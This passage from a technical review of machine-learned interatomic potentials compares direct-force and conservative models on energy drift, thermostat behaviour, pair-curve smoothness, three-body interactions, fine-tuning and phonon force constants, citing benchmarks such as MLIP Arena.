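A symmetric Jacobian shows that the forces come from some energy, but not necessarily the one the model reports. Hänseroth and Dreßler test whether the forces match the reported energy along a bond. Their program takes the closest pair of atoms in a cluster, moves one of them up to 0.15 Å either way along the bond, and records the energy and force at 31 points, or 9 for a single-precision model. It then estimates the slope of the energy, dE/ds, from neighbouring points and averages the mismatch between −dE/ds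 and the force along the bond. A mismatch of 0.05 eV/Å gets a score of 0.37. *MLIP Arena* (2025), a public benchmark of learned potentials, computes the same quantity under the name "conservation deviation".

Hänseroth and Dreßler demonstrated the test on a pair of atoms. One potential had the exact energy but forces derived from a slightly different energy, and it scored 0.43. Another had the same forces and the matching, less accurate energy, and it scored 1.00. Both would pass a closed-loop test, because a force that depends only on the distance between the atoms is the gradient of some energy. The bond test, in turn, can miss forces that are not the gradient of any energy. In the two-dimensional example, the component of the force along any line through the origin is exactly −kr, so a stretch along that line would miss the swirl.

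The equivalent check for stress uses the definition σ = (1/V) ∂E/∂ε, where E is the energy, V the volume and ε the strain. The program stretches or shears the cell slightly in six independent ways, moving the atoms with it, and compares the stress calculated from the change in energy with the stress the model predicts. When Hänseroth and Dreßler multiplied the Lennard-Jones stress by 1.5 and left the energies and forces exact, the score fell to zero.

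A further test compares how the stress responds to moving an atom with how the force on that atom responds to strain, since both are the same mixed derivative. The UMA models score below 0.47 on this test, although they score at least 0.74 on the simpler stress check. Hänseroth and Dreßler interpret this as a disagreement between the force and stress outputs. Other causes are possible, since NequIP gets its forces by differentiating an energy and still scores only 0.65. The program also relaxes the crystal before this test, and Hänseroth and Dreßler traced one score of zero to a relaxation that diverged.

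### Energy drift in simulation

The most familiar test is a simulation of isolated atoms at constant energy. *EquiFiLM* (2026) describes a typical procedure for a conservative model. The researchers brought the atoms to the chosen temperature, removed the thermostat, which controls temperature, and recorded the total energy at every step for 1.5 picoseconds. The energy stayed within a band 0.18 meV per atom wide, and its mean drifted by at most 0.010 meV per atom. The finite time step causes the fluctuations within this band, whereas non-conservative forces would cause a steady rise or fall in energy.

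A slope can have other causes. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, give the bound for the standard integration method as

|E(T) − E(0)| ≤ CΔt² + C_N Δt^N T

where Δt is the time step, T the simulated time and N the number of times the energy can be differentiated smoothly. The first term is the band, and the second grows with time and depends on how smooth the energy is. The bound assumes conservative forces, so a model needs both conservative forces and a smooth energy to pass.

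Fu and colleagues trained variants of one network, eSEN, and ran 81 simulations of inorganic materials and 7 of organic molecules, each 100 picoseconds long. The direct-force variant's energy drifted badly. Its force error on held-out crystals was 43.6 meV/Å, against 44.0 for the conservative one, so the ordinary test error did not reveal the problem. Energy also drifted in some conservative variants, including one that limited each atom's number of neighbours, which makes the energy jump when the neighbour list changes. Drift therefore shows that a model has a fault, but we need the static tests to identify it.

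In *MLIP Arena*, direct-force models drifted more as the simulated structures became less like the training data, and their simulations moved steadily towards such structures. Conservative models showed little of either effect.

Reversing all the velocities partway through a simulation does not test whether the forces conserve energy. The atoms will retrace their path under any force that depends only on their current positions, because the standard simulation method guarantees it. Hänseroth and Dreßler rotated every Lennard-Jones force by 0.05 radians, and the atoms still returned to their starting points to within rounding error. With the same rotated forces, the energy rose by 3.3 eV in 800 femtoseconds of a simulation that should have kept it constant.

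### Relaxation, heating and thermostats

Bigi and colleagues also tested how much non-conservative forces degrade results in ordinary use. They trained conservative and direct versions of PET on the same bulk-water data and compared them with general-purpose models. The first task was relaxation (geometry optimization), in which non-conservative forces can in principle make the atoms circle forever. The table gives the percentage of runs that converged within 1,000 steps.

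| Model | Forces | Single water molecules | Liquid water | Small organic molecules | Crystals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-v2 | direct | 69 | 9 | 1 | 76 |
| MACE-MP-0 | conservative | 94 | 83 | 94 | 99 |
| SevenNet | conservative | 81 | 88 | 92 | 97 |
| PET | direct | 75 | 52 | – | – |
| PET | conservative | 83 | 58 | – | – |

The gap between the two PET versions is much smaller than that between ORB-v2 and the conservative general models, and the PET comparison is cleaner. The convergence limits were strict, at 10⁻⁵ eV/Å for molecules and 10⁻⁴ eV/Å for bulk systems. Numerical precision also matters, because ORB-v2 at its default, lower precision converged in only 10% of crystal runs and almost never elsewhere. With FIRE, an algorithm that resembles damped motion, the direct PET model reached nearly the same water structure as the conservative one. Only the least accurate direct model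 failed outright, with forces that never fell below 0.1 eV/Å.

Simulations at constant energy were much worse. The direct PET model heated liquid water by about 7 kelvin per picosecond, and ORB-v2 heated it about ten times faster. ORB-v2 and EquiformerV2 also heated graphene, amorphous carbon and aluminium, while temperatures held steady with the conservative models. Bigi and colleagues call direct-force models "entirely useless" for constant-energy simulations.

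Many simulations use a thermostat, which could remove the extra heat. A Langevin thermostat applies friction and random kicks to each atom separately, and a shorter time constant makes it act more strongly. A global thermostat rescales all the velocities together. With a target of 300 kelvin, the excess temperatures were as follows, in kelvin:

| Thermostat and time constant | Direct PET: all atoms | H | O | ORB-v2: all atoms | H | O |
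|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin, 1,000 fs | 12.8 | 11.2 | 16.2 | 51.0 | 60.4 | 33 |
| Langevin, 100 fs | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| Langevin, 10 fs | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Global, 10 fs | 0.3 | −4.4 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 36.2 | −70 |

A strong Langevin thermostat controls the temperature but also disturbs the motion. With a time constant of 100 femtoseconds, it slowed diffusion by a factor of about 1.5, and with 10 femtoseconds, by about 5. The simulation must run longer to sample as many independent structures, which cancels the speed advantage of predicting forces directly.

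The global thermostat has little effect on diffusion and brings the average temperature to within 1 kelvin of the target. With ORB-v2, however, the hydrogen atoms were 36 kelvin too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 kelvin too cold. In equilibrium every element has the same temperature, so this is an error, and checking only the overall average would miss it. Rescaling the velocities to hold the total energy constant gave the same kind of mismatch.

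A more elaborate thermostat, which acts mainly on fast vibrations, failed to control the water's temperature with two of the models. The water reached 524 K with the direct PET model and 1,181 K with ORB-v2, compared with 303 K with MACE-MP-0. This fits the Jacobian results, in which the forces were least conservative for slow, long-range motions.

Directly predicted stresses cause similar problems at constant pressure. Bigi and colleagues combined conservative forces with direct stresses in one simulation of water. Without a thermostat, the simulation cell expanded rapidly. A thermostat stopped the expansion, but the cell settled at the wrong size.

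### Conservative and direct versions of ORB-v3

ORB-v3, the successor to ORB-v2, comes in conservative and direct versions, so comparing them shows what differentiation adds to one design. Hänseroth and Dreßler compared the two on the same backbone, the main body of the network. The conservative version scored 0.82 on the bond test and the direct version 0.21. Their scores were 0.42 and 0.13 on the Maxwell–Betti test, and 0.57 and 0.00 on the stress check.

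Because each score averages ten elements, the bond scores imply average mismatches of at least 10 and 78 meV/Å. Forces calculated by differentiating an energy should match its slope exactly, so the mismatch of at least 10 meV/Å needs an explanation. The program uses widely spaced points for single-precision models, and Hänseroth and Dreßler treat the measured residual as an upper limit on the true one. But the smooth Lennard-Jones potential has a residual of only about 0.6 meV/Å for silicon with the same spacing, so the more likely cause is that ORB-v3's energy varies too unevenly between the points to give an accurate slope. PET-OAM-XL, also in single precision, scores 0.997.

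The direct version of ORB-v3 still does better than any other direct-force model in the suite, and the direct eSEN models score about 0.01. Direct-force models can evidently learn to conserve energy in part, but none comes close to the conservative models.

### Equilibrium tests

Three more of the fourteen tests check for effects of non-conservative forces in a simulation at constant temperature. The first compares the temperature calculated from the atoms' speeds with an estimate from the average squared force divided by the average curvature of the energy. The second uses the virial theorem, by which the average of −Σ(R − R_eq)·F for bound atoms, where R_eq is the relaxed position, equals twice the internal kinetic energy. The third, equipartition, checks that the stiffness of each vibration multiplied by its mean squared amplitude equals the thermal energy, k_BT.

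The temperature, virial and equipartition ratios should all be 1. When Hänseroth and Dreßler added a swirling force to the Lennard-Jones potential, the temperature ratio fell to 0.17, the virial ratio fell to −34 and the median equipartition ratio rose to 161. The average force error was between 0.08 and 0.34 eV/Å.

Real models violate energy conservation much less, and the tests hardly distinguish between them. Each simulation follows 13 atoms at 30 kelvin for 1,100 steps after a short warm-up, which leaves a lot of random scatter. The median scores of the 64 potentials are 0.96, 0.93 and 0.87, compared with 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 for the exact Lennard-Jones control. The direct and conservative ORB-v3 models score almost the same on the virial test, 0.92 and 0.94, although the bond test shows a clear difference between them.

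The tests detect gross failures. Direct-force models have the four lowest virial scores, the lowest being 0.50. The equipartition test separates direct-force from conservative models less well, since the conservative models CHGNet and DPA-4C-Mini score about as low as the worst direct-force ones. Hänseroth and Dreßler treat all three tests as checks for serious faults and say that ranking the models would take much longer simulations.

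### The case for direct forces

Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues (2025) argue in *Orb-v3* that the choice between direct and conservative forces depends on the task, so they released both versions. On 1,000 atoms, they measured 125 steps per second for the direct model and 28 for the conservative one. With at most 20 neighbours per atom, the speeds were 217 and 41. The direct model was thus four to five times faster, more than the usual estimate of two to three. On 100,000 atoms, the conservative models ran out of memory, while the fastest direct model finished a prediction in under half a second.

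In tests by Rhodes and colleagues, predicting forces directly caused a modest loss of accuracy. On Matbench Discovery, the direct model scored 0.883 for identifying stable crystals and the conservative one scored 0.906. They also report competitive thermal conductivities. These tasks need only short relaxations or small displacements, so errors have little chance to build up. *ADAPT* (2025), a model with separate networks for energy and forces, relaxed structures better than a leading conservative model. It used FIRE, the algorithm that also suited direct forces in the tests by Bigi and colleagues.

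Predicting forces directly also reduces the computation needed for the second derivatives of the energy. *ReactionAtlas* (2026), which maps networks of chemical reactions with a direct-force model, gets these derivatives by differentiating the forces once. It uses the antisymmetric part of the resulting matrix to monitor how far the model departs from energy conservation, and reports that this part is very small.

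*Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* also argues in favour of direct forces that simulations with a thermostat have different requirements and should not be judged by constant-energy drift alone, and that a developer can build conservation into a network that predicts forces directly. The first point is fair, but the hydrogen and oxygen temperatures come from simulations with a thermostat, so that evidence still stands. For structures at a fixed temperature, Bigi and colleagues themselves found only small errors when they combined an accurate direct model with strong Langevin control. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, likewise say that the choice between learned forces and exact gradients depends on the application.

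The evidence against direct forces is therefore strongest for long simulations, especially where the rate of a process matters. Bigi and colleagues expect some of the faults to shrink as models and datasets grow, because the models are trained on conservative forces.

### Using both kinds of force

Developers cannot train a model to conserve energy by adding transformed copies of the training data, as they do for rotation, because the law constrains the derivatives of the forces. They could penalize asymmetry in the forces' Jacobian during training, but computing it takes too much time. Two faster remedies use directly predicted forces for speed and conservative forces for correctness.

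The first applies to training. Fu and colleagues trained eSEN on direct forces for 60 passes through the data, then removed the force output and trained for 40 more passes with forces computed as derivatives of the energy. This model had a lower validation error than one trained conservatively for 100 passes and took 40% less time to train. Bigi and colleagues used the same approach to match the accuracy of a conservative PET model in about a third of the usual training time. The finished model is fully conservative, but each prediction still takes the extra compute of differentiating the energy.

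Rhodes and colleagues found that their direct models overfitted the forces in one of the training sets, so they trained these models on the predictions of the conservative ORB-v3 instead. This improved the direct models' higher derivatives but did not make their forces conservative.

The second remedy reduces computing time and needs a model that predicts both kinds of force. The program moves the atoms with direct forces at every step, and at every M-th step it also computes the conservative forces and adds a correction equal to M times the difference between the two. With M = 8, simulations of water ran about 18% slower than with direct forces alone, whereas fully conservative ones took 92% longer. The water no longer heated up at constant energy, and with the global thermostat both hydrogen and oxygen stayed within 0.1 kelvin of the target temperature. The method also worked for an oxygen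 atom on an alloy surface and for water at constant pressure. With M = 16 the water heated up again, because the widely spaced corrections resonate with the fastest vibrations of the atoms.

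## Smoothness of the predicted energy and behaviour far from the training data

A model can conserve energy exactly and still predict an energy surface with the wrong shape. When forces are calculated by differentiating the energy, any false bump or hole in the surface changes the forces and therefore how the atoms move in a simulation. These errors tend to occur where training data are scarce, for example where atoms are much closer together or further apart than in an ordinary crystal.

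### The energy of two atoms

Two atoms far apart exert almost no force on each other, so their energy hardly changes with distance. As they approach, they usually attract, and the energy falls to a minimum at the bond length. At shorter distances the energy rises steeply because their electron clouds overlap and their nuclei repel. A graph of energy against distance therefore usually has a single well, and the force changes sign once, at the bottom of the well.

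Learned potentials depart from this shape in several ways. The curve may have a kink, where the force changes abruptly, or a false minimum, where a simulated pair can get stuck. The model may predict spurious forces at distances where the atoms should barely interact. At short range, the repulsive wall may be too low or even turn downwards, leaving a hole that atoms can fall into.

An average error can miss these defects because they are often narrow. Hänseroth and Dreßler showed this by adding two false features to a Lennard-Jones curve: a broad, low bump and a dip with half the amplitude and a tenth of the width. The dip's average energy error was 18 times smaller than the bump's, but the dip created a false minimum and made the force change sign two extra times. Their smoothness test, which penalizes such features and force spikes, scored the bump 0.98 and the dip 0.05.

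### Pair curves in MLIP Arena

For *MLIP Arena*, researchers place two atoms of the same element in an empty box and compute the energy and force every 0.01 Å. The scan begins at 0.9 times the covalent radius, which is less than half the usual bond length, and ends where the interaction should have died away. Tortuosity compares the total rise and fall of the energy with the least that a single well would need:

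tortuosity = T / (W + S)

The tortuosity is T/(W + S), where T is the sum of the absolute energy changes between successive points, W is the drop from the energy at the shortest distance to the lowest energy, and S is the rise from there to the energy at the longest distance. Suppose that the energy falls from 8 eV to −2 eV and then rises to 0. For a smooth well, T is 12 eV, the least possible, and the tortuosity is 1. A false dip 0.6 eV deep on the outer slope adds 1.2 eV to T and raises the tortuosity to 13.2/12, or 1.1. If the wall began at 98 eV, the same dip would give only 1.01, so a high wall can make a defect further out hard to detect.

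The energy jump is a sum over every point where the energy switches between rising and falling. Each point contributes twice the sum of the energy differences from its two neighbours. At a smooth minimum the neighbouring energies are almost equal, so the contribution is near zero, while a sudden step makes it large. The benchmark also counts changes of sign in the force. It measures repulsion with Spearman's coefficient, which is −1 if the energy always falls as the atoms move from the shortest distance to the one with the lowest energy. This coefficient depends only on the order of the energies, so a repulsive wall that is much too soft can still score −1.

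The table gives averages over the elements for seven of the 14 models tested.

| Model | Repulsion (ideal −1) | Energy jump, eV (ideal about 0) | Changes of sign in force (ideal 1) | Tortuosity (ideal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 | −0.997 | 0.010 | 1.4 | 1.006 |
| MatterSim | −0.980 | 0.008 | 2.8 | 1.021 |
| M3GNet | −0.991 | 0.029 | 3.5 | 1.016 |
| CHGNet | −0.992 | 0.291 | 2.3 | 2.279 |
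| ORB-v2 | −0.883 | 0.991 | 1.0 | 1.287 |
| eSEN | −0.692 | 5.562 | 4.0 | 1.838 |
| EquiformerV2 (OC22) | −0.415 | 64.837 | 21.7 | 15.880 |

The ideal values are approximate because the real curves of some elements have an energy barrier at intermediate distances. ORB-v2 has almost the right number of force reversals but a rough energy curve, which is possible because it predicts forces and energies separately.

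eSEN does badly here although it is among the best models for bulk crystals. When the researchers stretched and compressed 1,000 crystals to between 0.51 and 1.73 times their original volume, without relaxing the atoms, eSEN's energy curves had a tortuosity of 1.0004, the best of the ten models tested. In the smoothness test by Hänseroth and Dreßler, which moves one atom of a 13-atom cluster, three eSEN models trained on crystals score at least 0.997. *MLIP Arena* suggests that errors in the interactions between atoms cancel in a crystal, where each atom has many neighbours. An isolated pair has no such neighbours and hardly resembles the training data. A poor pair curve therefore matters less for an ordinary solid than for a gas or for atoms colliding at high energy.

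Weak repulsion also causes problems in solids at high pressure. The same benchmark includes 80 simulations that heat random mixtures from 300 to 3,000 kelvin while raising the pressure from zero to 500 gigapascals. ORB-v2 and many earlier models could not sustain simulations under these conditions. The criterion was lenient, since a step counted as valid if the structure still existed and had a finite energy.

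DFT is not a reliable reference at these short distances either. The usual calculations use a simplified description of the electrons close to each nucleus, which breaks down when the inner regions of two atoms overlap. The curve measures need no reference, but they can show only that the atoms repel, not whether the repulsion has the right strength.

### Stretching and compressing a bond in a molecule

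*From Evaluation to Design* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Bond Smoothness Characterization Test, which compares a model with DFT. The researchers chose a bond joining two parts of a molecule and moved the parts rigidly along the bond's axis, varying its length from half to twice the sum of the two atoms' covalent radii. They tested 485 molecules from the SPICE test set, with 100 DFT calculations for each, and left out bonds whose DFT energy was itself discontinuous because the calculation had not converged.

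The score is the force smoothness deviation (FSD). Let ΔF be the difference between the forces at a given bond length and those at the lowest-energy point of the scan, and let α be the distance that the parts have moved. Then

FSD = max over α of | d/dα log( ‖ΔF_model‖² / ‖ΔF_DFT‖² ) |.

If the model's forces are wrong by a constant factor, the ratio inside the logarithm stays the same and the FSD is zero. Near a false minimum, the model's ΔF can fall almost to zero while the DFT value does not, so the ratio changes abruptly. An FSD of 43 per Å means that at the worst point the ratio is changing by about 50% for every 0.01 Å. The FSD measures how suddenly the error changes, so a separate force error is needed to show how large it is.

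To test whether a low FSD means stable simulations, Liu and colleagues trained three versions of one network, MinDScAIP. They simulated seven molecules ten times each at three temperatures high enough to break bonds, and recorded the largest change in temperature within any 10 femtoseconds. A change much larger than the thermostat could cause in that time suggests a spurious force. The table gives the averages over 70 runs.

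| Version | FSD (1/Å) | Largest jump at 2,000 K | At 3,000 K | At 5,000 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 97.4 | 9,734 K | 813 K | 597 K |
| With weight decay | 76.3 | 1,904 K | 681 K | 509 K |
| With smoother distance and attention functions | 43.2 | 490 K | 614 K | 514 K |

The order of the three versions agrees with the FSD at 2,000 and 3,000 kelvin. At 5,000 kelvin the two modified versions are about equal. The unmodified version had its largest average jump at the lowest temperature, so a few extreme runs probably dominate that average. Computing the FSD took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 40 hours for the simulations. The FSD is therefore practical to use during model development, although the evidence comes from only three versions of one design.

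The same study shows that a smooth bond curve does not guarantee energy conservation. GemNet-T, an older network, had the lowest FSD at 33.8, but its energy drifted by 110.6 meV per atom in constant-energy simulations. MACE had an FSD of 62.1 and a drift of only 0.7 meV per atom. The direct-force version of MinDScAIP also had a lower FSD than the conservative version, 71.8 against 97.4, but by far the largest drift in the study.

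Liu and colleagues say a good score is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth surface, because the test moves rigid parts along a single line and does not twist or bend the molecule. They have not systematically tested how the FSD changes when the model's training data and the reference curves come from different functionals.

### Three atoms

Some defects appear only when a third atom is present. For atoms A, B and C, the part of the energy that pairs cannot account for is

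ΔE₃ = E(ABC) − E(AB) − E(BC) − E(AC) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C).

The single-atom energies are added back because each atom appears in two of the three pairs. If all forces act between pairs, as in the Lennard-Jones potential, ΔE₃ is zero at every distance. In real matter it is usually not zero when the atoms are close, but it must fall to zero when one atom moves far away, since that atom no longer affects the other two.

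Hänseroth and Dreßler start with an equilateral triangle and move B away from the other two in 16 steps, out to 12 Å. Their program divides the final value of ΔE₃ by its largest value along the way, then adds a penalty if ΔE₃ rose and fell instead of moving steadily towards zero. This test makes up half of the score, and a separate check that the force Jacobian is symmetric makes up the other half. If the Jacobian half is perfect, a combined deviation of 0.2 in the three-body half gives a total score of 0.61.

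The median score of the 59 models tested was also 0.61, and only four scored above 0.9: GRACE-FS-OAM, two versions of MACE-OMAT-0 and NequIP-OAM-XL. The program could not compute ΔE₃ for the five untested models because they cannot evaluate a single isolated atom.

If a model uses only neighbours within 6 Å, B has no neighbours at the end of the scan, and the terms in the formula should cancel exactly. Such a model should lose points mainly for an uneven approach to zero. UMA-S-1p1 and the eSEN and AllScaIP models trained on the OMol25 molecules scored between 0.01 and 0.06. Hänseroth and Dreßler interpret these scores as a spurious interaction that persists at large separations. This is plausible for AllScaIP because it connects every atom to every other.

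### Energy maps within a fixed crystal symmetry

A crystal's energy depends on many more atomic positions than the energy of a pair or triangle of atoms. Parackal, Armiento and Trybel (2026), in *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials*, leave only a few coordinates free by keeping the crystal's symmetry fixed, so that moving one atom also moves all equivalent atoms. They vary two of these coordinates over a grid, compute the energy at each point with the model and with DFT, and compare the two contour maps. They disregard grid points where atoms are closer than a minimum distance, which is about 1.1 Å for two nitrogen atoms.

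One test case was W₂N₃, a tungsten nitride first made at high pressure and absent from the training data of every model tested. All the models placed the energy minimum correctly, but in SevenNet-0 and CHGNet the energy dropped where atoms overlapped, the crystal equivalent of a short-range hole. An early MACE model had artefacts even where no atoms were too close, and these could send a relaxation that started nearby in the wrong direction.

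The map for AlTiN₃ showed a false minimum in MACE-MPA-0 that neither DFT nor the other MACE models had, and a relaxation with MACE-MPA-0 had become trapped there. This model has nearly ideal pair curves in *MLIP Arena* and the highest overall score in the suite by Hänseroth and Dreßler, so good results on either test do not guarantee that a model has no false minima for a particular crystal.

For Cu₂O₈S₄, a version of MACE fine-tuned on another dataset settled into a different structure from all the other models, and stayed there when Parackal and colleagues lifted the symmetry restriction. Disagreement with other models is weaker evidence of an error than disagreement with DFT, because the majority could be wrong. Parackal and colleagues recommend searching for new structures with models that have different training data and preferably different designs.

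The method's main limit is coverage. AlTiN₃ has six free coordinates, and each map varies only two of them. The researchers present three compounds and chose two because models had already disagreed about them, so the study cannot show how common false minima are.

### Where the defects come from

Some defects follow directly from a model's design. For example, some networks limit the number of neighbours per atom to save computation, which causes jumps in the energy. Networks that instead include every neighbour within a cutoff distance need an envelope, a function that fades an atom's influence to zero as it approaches the cutoff. Without an envelope, the energy's slope or higher derivatives jump when an atom crosses the cutoff.

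In the eSEN variants that Fu and colleagues trained, limiting the number of neighbours or omitting the envelope function broke energy conservation but raised the force error on held-out crystals by less than 1 meV/Å. They also tried describing each distance with 512 bell-shaped functions instead of 10, which lets the energy respond to very small movements. This broke energy conservation for inorganic materials, even though it reduced the force error on molecules from 6.4 to 5.4 meV/Å.

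Liu and colleagues kept the speed of a neighbour limit by making each atom's rank change gradually. The rank is normally the number of closer atoms, which can only change in whole steps. They replaced each step with a smooth curve, so a neighbour's influence fades to zero as its rank approaches the limit. This cut the energy drift from 19.1 to 0.7 meV per atom. The FSD fell only from 105 to 97.4, so most of the roughness along bonds had other causes.

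The researchers found one cause by examining a spike in the force ratio of a single molecule as its N–C bond stretched. MinDScAIP is a transformer, so it gives each neighbour an attention weight, and these weights changed rapidly at the bond lengths where the spike occurred. The researchers then made the weights respond more gradually, and separately widened the bell-shaped functions that describe distances.

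| Version of MinDScAIP | Force error (meV/Å) | FSD, all lengths | FSD, compressed | FSD, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 60 million parameters | 3.02 | 97.4 | 69.5 | 87.2 |
| Wider distance functions | 2.86 | 83.1 | 32.3 | 82.5 |
| More gradual attention | 3.06 | 75.5 | 63.3 | 62.0 |
| Both changes | 2.94 | 43.2 | 32.8 | 38.1 |
| Standard, 3.8 million parameters | 6.63 | 80.2 | 61.3 | 66.2 |

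The wider functions mainly helped with compressed bonds, where one short distance dominates the energy, while gradual attention helped with stretched ones. Neither change affected the force error much. The largest model had less than half the force error of the smallest but a higher FSD, so larger networks can evidently fit the data better and still behave more erratically away from it.

The same changes also helped near equilibrium. Liu and colleagues trained three versions on crystal data, with weak, moderate and strong smoothing. Their error scores for predicted thermal conductivity (κSRME, which runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2) were 0.77, 0.63 and 0.49, respectively.

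Missing data cause other defects. Structures with atoms very close together have high energies and rarely appear in training sets, so a model may not learn that the energy rises steeply there. Developers can add an explicit repulsion term, as in later MACE models. More varied data may also help. MatterSim has the same architecture as M3GNet but was much more stable in the simulations for *MLIP Arena*, so the difference must come from the training or the software. In the maps of AlTiN₃, the newer MACE-OMAT-0 agreed closely with DFT, which Parackal and colleagues credit to both its training data and refinements to its design.

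### A fine-tuned model with low error and a damaged surface

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a universal potential on a small set of calculations for one material. Hänseroth and Dreßler fine-tuned the small version of MACE-MP-0 to describe how a sulphur vacancy, the empty site left by a missing atom, moves through layered molybdenum disulphide (MoS₂). This movement has a high energy barrier, and universal models predict it poorly because their training data contain few structures along the path. They fine-tuned the model on 572 DFT calculations spread over 30 intervals of the path, with at least 14 in each.

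They fine-tuned the universal model in three ways. Naive fine-tuning adjusts every parameter freely. LoRA freezes the original parameters and trains small additional matrices. Multi-head replay trains on the new data and part of the original data at the same time, with a separate output for each. All three models reproduced the DFT barrier much better than the universal model. The researchers then measured force errors on 200 held-out MoS₂ structures from the same simulation as the training data, and ran their fourteen tests on small structures of molybdenum. They also tried the models on a crystal of S₈ (rings of eight sulphur atoms), which was not in the fine-tuning data.

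| Model | Force error on MoS₂ (eV/Å) | Overall score in the suite | Force error on S₈ (eV/Å) | Simulation of S₈ at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 0.252 | 0.91 | 0.175 | completed 10,000 steps |
| Naive | 0.055 | 0.04 | 0.501 | failed at step 140 |
| LoRA | 0.060 | 0.88 | 0.791 | completed 10,000 steps |
| Multi-head | 0.151 | 0.99 | 0.578 | completed 10,000 steps |

The naive model had the lowest force error on MoS₂ and the lowest of the three fine-tuned models on S₈. In the simulation, however, it heated the crystal to 1,960 kelvin within 100 steps and returned invalid positions at step 140. Neither force error indicated this problem, which the suite flagged in 76 seconds without any DFT calculations.

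After fine-tuning, the naive model still passed the symmetry and energy conservation tests because MACE has those properties built in. It scored zero on the three-atom test because its three-body energy no longer faded with distance, and zero on the stress and force response test because the crystal relaxation ran out of control. Its smoothness score was 0.64. Its overall score of 0.04 depends on the very small minimum score that the suite assigns to a failed test. With a minimum of 10⁻³, the overall score would be about 0.26, still far below those of the other models.

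The experiment used one base model, one material and one simulation per model, and all three simulations that finished count equally, so it cannot show that a score of 0.99 is safer than one of 0.88. The individual tests do not reliably predict failure either, since LoRA had the worst smoothness score of the four, 0.20, and still completed its run. Completing a run is also a weak standard, because the multi-head model's average force error on S₈ was about twice the size of the forces themselves, so its simulation was stable but probably not accurate. Someone interested only in the vacancy in MoS₂ might reasonably prefer the naive model's lower error, provided that the simulation never leaves the structures the model was trained on.

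## Atomic vibrations and heat conduction

A short-wavelength error in a model's energy becomes more serious with each derivative. If a model adds a ripple with an amplitude of 1 meV and a wavelength of 0.5 Å to an otherwise perfect energy, the forces are wrong by at most 12.6 meV/Å, an ordinary error for a universal potential. The second derivative is wrong by up to 0.16 eV/Å² and the third by up to 2 eV/Å³. A crystal's vibrations depend on the second derivatives of the energy, and its ability to conduct heat depends on the third derivatives as well, so these properties test details of the energy surface that have little effect on force errors.

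### Phonons and force constants

In a relaxed crystal the forces are zero, so the energy changes only at second order when the atoms move slightly:

E ≈ E₀ + ½ Σ Φ_ab u_a u_b, with Φ_ab = ∂²E/∂u_a∂u_b.

Here u_a is a small displacement of one coordinate of one atom, and the force constants Φ_ab act like the stiffnesses of springs between the atoms. To find the vibrations, a program divides each force constant by √(m_a m_b), where m_a and m_b are the masses of the two atoms. It then adds up the contributions from all the repeated cells for a wave with wavevector q, which sets the wave's direction and wavelength. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix are the squared frequencies ω², and each eigenvector describes a pattern of motion, called a phonon mode. A crystal with n atoms per cell has 3n modes at each wavevector.

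The usual way to get the force constants is to move one atom by about 0.01 Å, find the forces on all the atoms and calculate Φ_ab ≈ −ΔF_b/Δu_a (Koker, Gangan and colleagues, 2026, *PFT*). The supercell must be large enough that the displaced atom does not interact with its own periodic copies, which often takes hundreds of atoms. The procedure is the same whether the forces come from DFT or from a learned potential.

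### Rigid motions must cost no energy

Shifting a whole crystal does not change the distances between its atoms, so the force constants that link one atom to all the atoms, itself included, must add up to zero. This exact constraint is called the acoustic sum rule.

A chain of identical atoms shows what happens when a model breaks it. Let the atoms have mass m and spacing a, with a spring of stiffness k between neighbours. The force constants are 2k for an atom with itself and −k with each neighbour, which add up to zero, and the frequencies are given by

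ω² = (2k/m)(1 − cos qa).

At q = 0 all the atoms move together and ω is zero. If a model gives 2k − δ instead of 2k, ω² falls by δ/m at every wavevector. With δ = 0.01k, ω² becomes negative for qa below 0.1, about 3% of the way from q = 0 to the wavevector of the shortest possible wave. A small violation produces imaginary frequencies in a narrow region around q = 0, the point physicists call Γ.

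DFT calculations can break the rule too. In *The Physical Significance of Imaginary Phonon Modes in Crystals*, Pallikara, Kayastha and colleagues (2022) explain that many programs represent the electron density on a grid of points, so the energy changes slightly when the crystal moves relative to the grid. Researchers can use a finer grid or correct the forces afterwards, although the correction sometimes leaves distorted frequencies near Γ. The correction would also hide a model's violation of the rule, so anyone testing a model should measure the violation first.

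Most learned potentials calculate energies from the relative positions of atoms, so they obey the acoustic sum rule to within rounding error. Models that predict forces directly may obey only half of it. Their forces stay the same when all the atoms shift together by the same amount, but displacing one atom can still produce a net force on the crystal.

### The curvature test

Hänseroth and Dreßler include a broader version of this check in their fourteen-test suite. Their program relaxes a 13-atom cluster with the model's forces and calculates the full matrix H of the energy's second derivatives from 78 force evaluations. Three rigid shifts and three rigid rotations must not change the energy, so Hv must be zero for each of these six directions v. The residual is the largest of the six values of ‖Hv‖/‖H‖, and a residual of 0.005 lowers the score to 0.37.

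The program also counts the eigenvalues whose magnitude is less than 1% of the largest one. There should be six, and the program multiplies the score by 0.37 for each extra or missing one. It does the same for each negative eigenvalue whose magnitude exceeds this threshold, since a relaxed cluster should have none.

The Lennard-Jones control scored 0.999, and none of the 64 pretrained potentials matched it. The best were eSEN-30M-OAM, at 0.86, and the large version of MACE-MP-0, at 0.84. The median was 0.61, and ORB-v2, the EquiformerV2 models and the direct-force eSEN models scored between 0.01 and 0.05. The naively fine-tuned MACE model whose simulation failed scored 0.02. Hänseroth and Dreßler conclude that rigid motions raise the energy in these models and that the weakest ones also have false imaginary modes. They recommend checking any learned potential in this way before using it for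 vibrations.

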